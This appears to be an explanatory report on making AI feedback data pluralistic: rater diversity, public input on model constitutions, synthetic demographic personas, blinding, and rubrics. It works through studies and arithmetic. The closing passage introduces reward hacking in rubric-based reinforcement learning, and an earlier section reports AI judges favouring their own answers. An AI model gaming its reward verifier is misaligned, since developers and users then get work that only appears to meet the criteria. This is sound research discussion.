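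Recruiting different people achieves little if they all choose between similar answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Meta. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose between four answers to each. One was a Llama model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one balanced them. For example, a chatbot might offer someone struggling with a loss the support of faith or secular advice about healing.

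Most of the prompts tested two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between traditional, often religious, values and secular, rational ones. The other is between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had an AI judge classify the answers. It classified nearly all the English answers as secular and self-expressive.

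Fifty-nine percent of people scored lower than every model on at least one of the two contrasts, meaning they were more traditional or more security-minded.

That percentage is rough, because each person's score came from only about seven prompts per contrast. Someone choosing at random among the three selected answers would score at least 0.2 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale about a quarter of the time. Some of the variety among people is therefore noise. The models' scores were averages over many more answers, so chance affected them less. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

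Raters can teach a model less when the answers they choose between express similar values. Developers usually sample these answers independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. A rater who always wanted the traditional answer could therefore have chosen it for at most 15% of prompts. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, because a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

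To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

Researchers tested whether deliberately varying the candidate answers improves training. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose the answer that better fitted one value, such as tradition. When the candidates were sampled independently, models fine-tuned on these choices beat the original model on that value little more than half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When a single model produced deliberately different candidates, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90% of the time.

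The judge's goal stayed the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the candidate answers. However, the same judge also scored the finished models, and it had matched human labels on only 78 to 86% of test comparisons. The models may have learned some of the judge's quirks along with the value. Answers written to represent different values may also be caricatures that few people would choose over a better version.

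Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. The raters were a separate group from the 15,000 survey participants: 3,603 people hired through a labelling platform in the same five countries. About 2,200 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which the researchers deliberately avoid calling representative. The researchers paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

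At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, compared with one person per prompt in PRISM, so researchers can measure how much raters disagree about the same answers. The raters also explained 44% of their choices, which may help researchers distinguish a difference in values from a mistake.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask the public how a chatbot should behave instead of asking people to rate its answers for training. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write one.

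The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's data did not allow it. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and voted on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275.

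They kept the statements that were popular in both of the opinion groups identified from the votes, multiplying the groups' agreement rates so that strong opposition in either group would exclude a statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. A statement needed a combined score of about 0.72, so at least 72% of each group had to agree, but a minority spread across both groups could still be outvoted. If a minority made up 10% of each group and rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass.

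About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

The public model gave fewer stereotyped answers in all nine categories of a standard bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

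The public model's survey answers matched the political opinions of every group of Americans, from very liberal to very conservative, two or three percentage points less well than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined political questions more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. What people want from a chatbot can thus differ from their own political opinions, so a model that does what they want may look less representative in an audit.

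The experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but it does not show that public authorship caused the improvement. Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by adding a principle about disability. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

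OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes to the document, then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individually targeted persuasion at scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision.

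In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this, since people who rank single answers do not see what happens when a model produces millions of them. But it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also focused on the preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

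*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows how easily condensing people's views can remove those disagreements. The same participants rated and wrote criteria for good answers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted the chatbot to include relevant Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed list of four criteria contains neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these short lists often reflect the pool's dominant views.

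### Who counts as the public

Anthropic consulted American adults who had heard of generative AI, and OpenAI consulted people in 19 countries who could read English. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) considers several other groups that could count as the public, including a chatbot's users, poll respondents and anyone who chooses to report a problem.

The choice of whom to consult can change the answer. Dai describes polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that consulted only its users would miss people who avoid chatbots but are still affected by them, such as job applicants whose CVs are screened by a chatbot.

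Conversations with real users show what people do with a chatbot, but rarely why they do it or what happens afterwards. Researchers can recruit study participants and ask them about both. Dai points out that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. People who accept that rate may differ from those who do not, even if the two groups match on every census category.

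### Checking who the raters are

Developers usually have to rely on what raters say about their own backgrounds. Goyal and colleagues used what raters had told the vendor, and received the ratings under pseudonyms to protect privacy. Pseudonyms make it harder for researchers to detect false claims, which distort samples of small groups the most.

Suppose 2% of people outside a group claim to belong to it, perhaps because the job pays well. If the group makes up 10% of applicants, about 15% of those who claim membership will be impostors, but if it makes up 1%, about 66% will be. In the second case, the developer could pay for a specialised pool made up mostly of outsiders.

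Even a rater with the right background may use AI to do the rating. Contractors on OpenAI's projects told Cox that employers had dismissed people for this, and one had lost a job this way. The supplier Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Internal instructions told reviewers not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead. Warning signs included repetitive words and very fast completion, which could also make an honest contractor look suspicious.

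Raters' use of AI to judge answers is especially harmful in a diverse pool. If raters from five countries all ask the same chatbot which answer is better, the developer collects the chatbot's choice five times, labeled as the views of people from five countries.

Another contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer and otherwise chose at random without paying attention. In a large pool, a few such people do little harm. If 70% of honest raters prefer answer A and 5% of the pool reverses its choices, A's share falls only to 68%. But in a specialised pool with five raters per item, one saboteur could supply a fifth of the ratings. Repeated questions and comparisons with other raters can expose someone who answers at random, but a strict agreement threshold would also remove honest people with unusual views.

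### AI models in place of group members

Because recruiting and checking people is expensive, some developers and researchers instead ask a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a Black woman. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the mixed record of this approach in surveys. Argyle and colleagues found that models given demographic profiles could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, but Bisbee and colleagues found that such models can misrepresent how opinion varies within and between groups.

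*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. It compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the spread among real people in each demographic group, using the same kind of alignment score as Elle. When given no demographic profile, every model trained to follow instructions matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than those with less education.

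Adding a profile reduced alignment with some groups. When these models answered as Black raters, their alignment with real Black raters fell by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Alignment with Black women's ratings of offensiveness fell by 0.087. Alignment with White raters rose slightly on average. Larger models predicted ratings better overall but made no better use of the profiles.

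The models appear to have exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes in average rating were:

| Profile and task | Real group's difference from the average rater | Change when the model received the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Woman, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Profiles did bring the models' politeness ratings closer to those of some groups, but mostly because nearly any profile raised them. Without profiles, the models had rated emails as less polite than people did.

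Models without instruction training did not show the same harm, and on average profiles helped them for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training is the cause. Their comparison with human ratings is rough, because each text had only about six ratings and a group's view of it often came from one or two people. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

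*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It finds that, under common conditions, models can predict a group's average opinion better than human raters can, including raters from the group. One reason is that a model's predictions vary less than individual people's ratings.

Both findings can be true. Suppose individual ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a model's prediction is always 0.4 points too high, giving it a squared error of 0.16. The average of n raters has an expected squared error of 1/n, so the model is more accurate than the average of six raters (0.17) but less accurate than the average of seven (0.14).

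That comparison is for a single item. Over thousands of items, the raters' random errors largely cancel out, but the model's 0.4-point error remains, and a reward model can learn it. Simulated raters may therefore be useful for choosing which items to send to real members of a group, but they are a risky source of training data. The developer still needs ratings from real members to measure the model's error.

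## Blind evaluation

A developer can also keep its existing raters and change what they know. Blinding hides information that should not affect a rating, so that raters judge the answer and not its source. What a developer hides determines which bias it can remove:

| Hidden from raters | Bias this could remove |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | Favouring a model because of its reputation or its maker |
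| Whether a person or an AI wrote the text | Scoring a text lower, or higher, because an AI wrote it |
| The author's identity | Prejudice about gender, race or status |
| Other raters' votes | Copying the majority |
| The hypothesis under test | Giving the answer that the researchers seem to want |

Hiding raters' votes from one another helps because aggregation works best when their errors are independent. Suppose each of five raters has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers. If they vote separately, the majority is right 68% of the time. If four of them copy the first person's vote, the majority is right only 60% of the time, even though all five agree. Raters who work alone rarely see each other's votes, but a shared chat channel for hard cases, like the one Anthropic kept, can have a similar, milder effect.

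Raters who guess a study's hypothesis may try to confirm it or may avoid answers that would make them look prejudiced. The raters in Goyal's identity-based pools could have guessed the hypothesis.

### Expectations about a model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's description affects people's opinion of it. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each participant read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a worse model from the same family, and a third about a better one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

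The descriptions affected people's ratings before they had typed a word:

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gaps between the top and bottom rows correspond to a Cohen's d of 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. After participants used the model to recreate an image, write a message about a sales job and invent funny acronyms, the gaps narrowed but did not close. Participants' changes of opinion depended much more on whether the model had met their expectations than on the quality of the work they had produced, which was almost unrelated.

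The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, while better models did produce better work. But the margin of error was wide enough that the description could have had an effect almost as large as that of moving up one level of model. GPT-5's scores also correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30), though the human raters agreed with each other no better.

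Each participant rated one model after a whole session and never compared two answers side by side. The experiment is therefore most informative about satisfaction surveys and ratings that users give inside a product whose name the developer can hardly hide. It is weaker evidence about paid raters who compare unlabelled answers.

The descriptions also changed how people used the model. In the acronym task, those who expected a better model sent more and shorter messages. The acronyms they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording as those of people who expected a worse model. A developer that collects ratings of conversations should therefore hide the model's name before the conversation begins, because hiding it only at the rating stage would leave these differences in the data.

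### Labels that say "human" or "AI"

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from Mechanical Turk workers in an early label-swapping experiment. The workers chose between a text by a person and one by an AI model. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) report a similar experiment on literary style, run in 2025. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They paired 30 of the retellings with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles, then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage of each pair matched the style better.

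| Judges and task | AI text chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| AI models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| People, rewritten introductions | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| People, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| People, persuasive writing | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

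The first two rows are from Haverals and Martin, and the other three are from Zhu and colleagues. Without labels, every group slightly preferred the AI text or was evenly split, and every group shifted towards whichever text was labelled as human-written.

Queneau's fame may explain part of the shift in literary style. One label named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4, so some participants may have deferred to a celebrated author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found similar effects, but only with AI models as judges. The bias was larger in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, whose labels named nobody, so fame cannot be the only cause. Nobody knows why the two experiments differ so much, but workers in a hurry may rely on a label when the texts take several minutes to compare.

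In most RLHF data, a model wrote both answers, so a bias against AI text cancels out. The bias matters when a developer mixes human and AI text, for example by asking raters to compare a chatbot's answer with a human expert's. With correct labels, people chose the human-written introduction over the AI's 64.8% of the time, a reward gap of 0.61 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Without labels, the gap was 0.05 in favour of the AI's version.

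The reward model usually receives the texts without the labels, so it would associate the 0.61 with whatever distinguishes the two kinds of writing, such as sentence length or vocabulary. It could then penalise those features in answers that have no label. Blinding the raters would prevent this with almost no effort.

AI systems used as raters can also be biased by being told who wrote a text. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that labelling a text "Claude" raised the scores that AI judges gave it, regardless of who wrote it, and labelling it "Gemini" lowered them. The labels affected judges' overall choices of the best text more than their scores for particular qualities such as coherence, which is one argument for giving judges written criteria. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points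 out that real model names make such results hard to interpret, because a judge that favours the "Claude" label may be favouring itself or a model with a good reputation.

### When hiding information hurts

Some information about an author helps a rater understand the text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English (AAE), in which words that would be insults elsewhere can be friendly. A filter trained on one widely used set of crowdworkers' labels wrongly flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that the crowd had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

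The researchers then had Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three versions of the task. One version showed only the tweet. Another gave its likely dialect, as estimated by software, and told workers to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The last asked them to consider the author's likely race directly. For the AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was:

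| What the rater knew | Could offend anyone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the rater.

A drop in offensiveness ratings is an improvement only if the original ratings were too high. The sample deliberately included tweets that earlier raters had called abusive or hateful, and some may deserve the label in any dialect. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Besides giving workers information, the instructions told them to think about race. Ratings of the same tweets by AAE speakers would show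 whether the information made the other workers' judgments more accurate or just more lenient.

Information about the author's likely race changed the "yes" answers by 12 points, about as much as the human and AI labels changed choices between literary passages. Whether a developer should hide information therefore depends on its relevance to the question, not on how much it shifts the answers. An author's identity can determine whether a word in a tweet is a slur or a greeting, but it is irrelevant to judging how well a passage imitates a telegram. A developer could hide the model's name and still tell raters where the user lives, what dialect they write in or whether they are a child.

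### Orchestra auditions and peer review

The best-known evidence for blinding comes from music. In the 1970s and 1980s, most major American orchestras began to put a screen between the jury and the candidates, and some laid carpet so that the sound of a candidate's shoes would not reveal that she was a woman. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used records from eight orchestras to compare auditions with and without screens. They concluded that screens made juries more impartial, and estimated from lists of orchestra members that blind auditions may account for a quarter of the rise in the proportion of women.

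The detailed results are much less certain than the study's reputation suggests. A simple comparison points the other way, with women doing slightly worse than men in fully blind auditions and slightly better in others. Goldin and Rouse think screens attracted more women who were less qualified, though they could not demonstrate this. They therefore compared the same musicians with and without a screen:

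| Stage | Change in women's chances relative to men's (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round, when no semifinal followed | +11 | 7 |
| Semifinal | −24 | 13 |
| Final | +33 | 18 |
| Whole audition | +1 | 1 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, which usually requires an estimate to be about twice its standard error. Some of the samples were also tiny. Among musicians who had played finals both with and without a screen, women won four of 17 attempts with one and two of 23 without.

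In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a blog post from 2019, Jonatan Pallesen went through these tables and concluded that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that screens helped women. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* called the study's findings significantly overstated. The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) defended the study partly on the ground that blind auditions are a real practice rather than a laboratory setup, which is true but does not make the estimates more precise.

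The critics are right about the statistics, but a nonsignificant result does not show that screens have no effect. Fewer than 3% of candidates won an audition, so one extra percentage point would greatly improve a woman's chances. The data are compatible with a benefit of that size, a much larger one, or a small harm. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) reports that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after they introduced screens.

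Newer French data suggest one reason an average effect might be hard to find. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, analysed 1,339 performances from the later rounds of competitions at 13 orchestras. When juries could see the candidates, they tended to favour women for instruments that mostly women play, such as the flute, and men for those that mostly men play, such as the trombone. When candidates played behind a screen, the pattern reversed. Parodi and colleagues think this is because a woman who persists with the trombone through years of training has had to be unusually good. For instruments that similar numbers of men and women play, the screen made no difference.

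The French orchestras did not assign screens at random, so other differences between blind and open rounds may have contributed to these results. A study that averaged over all instruments could miss these biases, because they work in opposite directions. Similarly, if raters overrate a famous model's code and underrate its poetry, a comparison of average scores with and without names could show no bias.

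Blinding can also remove a bias in favour of an underrepresented group. Parodi and colleagues cite Breda and Hillion's research on French teaching exams. In male-dominated subjects such as physics, women ranked higher in the oral exam, where examiners could see them, than in the anonymous written one. The two exams may test different skills, which could also explain some of the difference.

Academic journals often use double-blind peer review, in which reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. Goldin and Rouse compare it to the audition screen and cite an experiment that the economist Rebecca Blank published in 1991. The *American Economic Review* randomly assigned submitted papers to reviewers who knew the author's name or reviewers who did not. Reviewers who did not know the name were more critical, and the journal accepted fewer of the papers they reviewed, but the effect did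 not differ significantly between male and female authors. Reviewers could still identify who had written nearly half of the anonymous papers.

### Recognising a model by its style

Raters may be able to identify a chatbot in the same way. ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", and later its frequent mentions of goblins, gave attentive readers a clue that hiding its name would not remove. Morabito and colleagues note that anonymity works only if users cannot identify the model from its output.

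In 2024, Zhu and colleagues asked workers which of two unlabelled texts a person had written. The workers did little better than guessing, choosing correctly about half the time for rewritten introductions and persuasive writing, and 57% of the time for summaries. But each worker saw only a few pairs. A contractor who reads one company's chatbot all day has far more practice, and telling two chatbots apart is a different task from telling a chatbot from a person.

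Blinding removes only part of the bias if some raters still recognise the source. If 30% of raters recognise it, and this affects them as much as the labels affected readers of the Queneau passages, about 4 of the 13.7 points would remain (0.3 × 13.7). A developer can estimate the share of raters who recognise the source by asking them, after they have finished, to guess which model wrote each answer. If four models are equally likely, guesses that are right much more than 25% of the time mean that the blinding has partly failed. Using one program to rewrite every answer in the same style would hide the source better, but it would also erase differences in tone and clarity that the developer wants raters to judge.

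Hiding names does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank answers to 200 medical questions, once without names and once with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias towards its own answers was 0.78 places in the ranking when names were hidden and 0.54 when they were shown. Across all eight judges, showing the names slightly reduced the bias. A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them. It may reward the qualities that its training taught it to produce, much as a human rater may prefer answers that resemble their own opinions.

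### Values that blinding leaves in place

A rater who knows nothing about the source still brings their own politics, taste and knowledge to the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula can show what blinding changes, if the reward gap for a given rater has three parts:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(quality + fit with the rater's values + reputation)

Suppose two answers about the death penalty are equally good, so the quality term is zero. Answer A fits the values of left-leaning raters (+0.8) and conflicts with those of right-leaning raters (−0.8). It also comes from a well-known model, whose name adds 0.4 for all raters. In another version, the name adds 0.4 for left-leaning raters and subtracts 0.4 for right-leaning ones.

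| | Left-leaning raters choose A | Right-leaning raters choose A | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name shown, both groups admire the model | 77% | 40% | 37 |
| Name shown, only the left admires it | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Name hidden | 69% | 31% | 38 |

Hiding the model's name removes its unfair advantage when both groups of raters admire it, but leaves their ratings as far apart as before. If the model's reputation is partisan, hiding the name brings the ratings closer together, but the gap caused by the groups' different values remains.

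The party split over Grok and Claude suggests that some models have partisan reputations, so developers should hide model names from raters. But in the experiment that found this split, most people returned to the same model even when neutral labels replaced the names. HUMAINE's participants did not know which models they were comparing either, and older and younger people still ranked them differently.

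## Standardised rubrics

Blinding leaves raters free to judge an answer by their own values. A rubric limits that freedom by specifying what to look for and how much each point counts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which divide quality into criteria that raters score separately.

### One answer scored two ways

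A user tells a chatbot that their father has had chest pain for an hour and asks what could be causing it. The chatbot replies that it could be indigestion, a pulled muscle or a heart problem, and suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow if the pain continues. The reply is kind and easy to follow. When the developer asks for an overall score from 1 to 5, a layperson gives it a 4. A nurse gives it a 1 because it could delay treatment for a heart attack. The average of 2.5 does not show what the raters disagreed about.

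The developer then gives both raters this rubric, in which a negative weight marks something the answer should avoid:

| Criterion | Weight | Present? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | No | 0 |
| Names a heart problem as a possible cause | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Asks about other warning signs | 3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests waiting | −6 | Yes | 0 |

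The answer earns 6 of 25 points, or 24%. Both raters should reach this score, because a layperson can see that the answer never mentions an ambulance, even without knowing why that matters. The rubric's author has supplied the medical knowledge, which could help lay raters catch errors they tend to miss.

The rubric's author also chose how much each criterion counts. Swapping the weights of the ambulance and plain-language criteria would raise the score to 56% without changing any of the raters' verdicts.

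Separate criteria let a developer measure agreement (kappa) on each one and rewrite those that raters interpret differently. Rao and Callison-Burch also expect separate scoring to reduce halo effects, but it may not remove them in people, since Hosking's crowdworkers let a general impression affect their separate ratings of accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch's software, Autorubric, sends each criterion to an AI judge in a separate request, whereas a person cannot forget the rest of the answer between criteria.

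### Detailed guidelines and short definitions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should decide in advance whether to ask raters for their own views (descriptive instructions) or to have them apply a single given standard (prescriptive instructions).

To compare the two, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

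| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. It is low in the first two groups, despite agreement above 70%, because one label was much more common than the other. The figures imply that these raters would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

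The short definition did not increase agreement. Raters who received it disagreed about mostly the same posts as raters who gave their personal opinions, so they probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. Developers who tell raters to reward "harmless" answers and explain little more may have the same problem.

Röttger and colleagues did not compare raters by background, but high agreement limits how far groups can differ. If the 20 raters with detailed guidelines had come from two groups of ten, the groups could have been completely opposed on at most 12% of the posts. The limit would be 50% for the raters who gave personal opinions. A smaller group could differ from the rest on more posts at the same level of average agreement. Two of the 20 raters with detailed guidelines could have opposed all the others on a third of the posts, and average agreement would still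 have been 93.7%.

### Teachers and a child's story

In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) directly tested whether a rubric reduces bias. He asked 1,549 American teachers to grade a short handwritten story by a second-grade boy about his weekend. The story had two versions, which differed only in the name of the boy's brother, Dashawn or Connor, chosen to suggest a Black or a white author. Each teacher was randomly assigned one version.

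Teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no explanation of what grade level meant. They then rated it with a four-level rubric that ranged from failing to recount an event to recounting it in well-elaborated detail.

| Share of teachers giving the story a passing rating | White author | Black author |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scale: at grade level or above | 35% | 30% |
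| Rubric: recounts an event with some detail, or better | about 37% | about 37% |

The gap on the vague scale was 4.7 percentage points before rounding. Quinn found no evidence of bias on the rubric, but if about half the teachers saw each version, the margin of error for the rubric gap was roughly five points. The experiment could therefore have missed a bias nearly as large as the one on the vague scale.

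Quinn discusses other limits in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. The two scales had different numbers of points, and every teacher used the vague scale first. The rubric also covered only one quality of the writing, so its narrower focus may have mattered as much as its clearer wording. Teachers had a simple task and no time limit, but earlier research suggests that rubrics make grading more reliable only if teachers learn how to use them. Quinn called for experiments with other scales and other kinds of work, and the result needs repeating because it is based on a single story.

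On the vague scale, white teachers were about eight points less likely to pass the story when its author seemed to be Black, while teachers of colour showed no such gap. Quinn regards these comparisons as exploratory. Contrary to his expectation, neither a test of implicit associations nor a question about warmth towards each race predicted bias in a teacher's grading. But in Sap's study of racist posts, raters' stated racial beliefs were the best predictor of their ratings. Only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the implicit test, so Quinn may have missed a modest relationship. If attitudes do not predict bias, a developer could not find biased raters by testing for them, and changing the task would be more practical than screening raters.

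A rubric may also help where blinding fails because the revealing detail is part of the text. The brother's name was part of the story, just as a dialect is part of a user's message and a recognisable style is part of a chatbot's answer.

### Agreement on a biased standard

High agreement shows that raters applied the same standard, but that standard may be unfair. A rubric might deduct points for bad grammar and list "she be working" as an error, although the phrase is grammatical in African American English. Raters of every ethnicity who followed the rubric would mark down the same answers, and agreement could be perfect (a kappa of 1). Recruiting more Black raters would not help, because they too would have to follow the rubric instead of their own judgment. With a vaguer instruction, some raters would have accepted the phrase, and their disagreement would have alerted the developer to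 the problem.

Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse raters even for prescriptive work, because no guideline covers every case and raters fill the gaps with their own judgment. They also warn that guidelines may leave out minority beliefs if marginalised people do not help write them. A developer could ask a varied pool for personal opinions on a sample of answers, find the answers that divide groups, and then write rules for those cases.

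Even a fair rubric defeats the purpose when, in Coyne's terms, the raters are there as evidence of what a community thinks.

### Physicians who disagree about criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to test chatbots' medical answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, the physicians wrote criteria for judging the chatbot's reply.

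HealthBench also checks whether physicians apply its criteria consistently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from this check, in which 186 of the physicians judged whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They found the criterion met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could be due to chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, works out at only about 0.37. HealthBench's developers reported that agreement between physicians ranged from 55 to 75%, apparently on a different measure. An AI grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

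These experts agreed with each other much less than Röttger's raters did when given detailed guidelines. One likely reason is that many of the criteria require judgment, for example about whether an answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty. Criteria with more evaluative language produced more disagreement, but the effect was small.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. A physician's background is the same in every verdict they give, so any effect of country, gender or training on average strictness can explain at most that 2.4%. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to individual cases.

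Some of that 81.8% reflects real differences between answers rather than disagreement, since some meet a criterion and others do not. Judging by how often pairs of physicians disagreed, about 60% of the total variance comes from physicians reaching different verdicts on the same case. Background could still contribute to this disagreement, for instance if physicians from one country were stricter only about emergencies. This cannot be tested with the public data, which identify physicians only by anonymous numbers.

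Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked important facts or had ambiguous wording, with odds 2.55 times as high as in cases without uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed no more than usual. A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by giving raters the missing facts. But missing facts and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreement would remain.

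### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on rubric scores. An AI system called a verifier usually checks the criteria, because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula for the reward:

reward = [sum of w × g over desirable criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over undesirable criteria] / sum of |w| over all criteria

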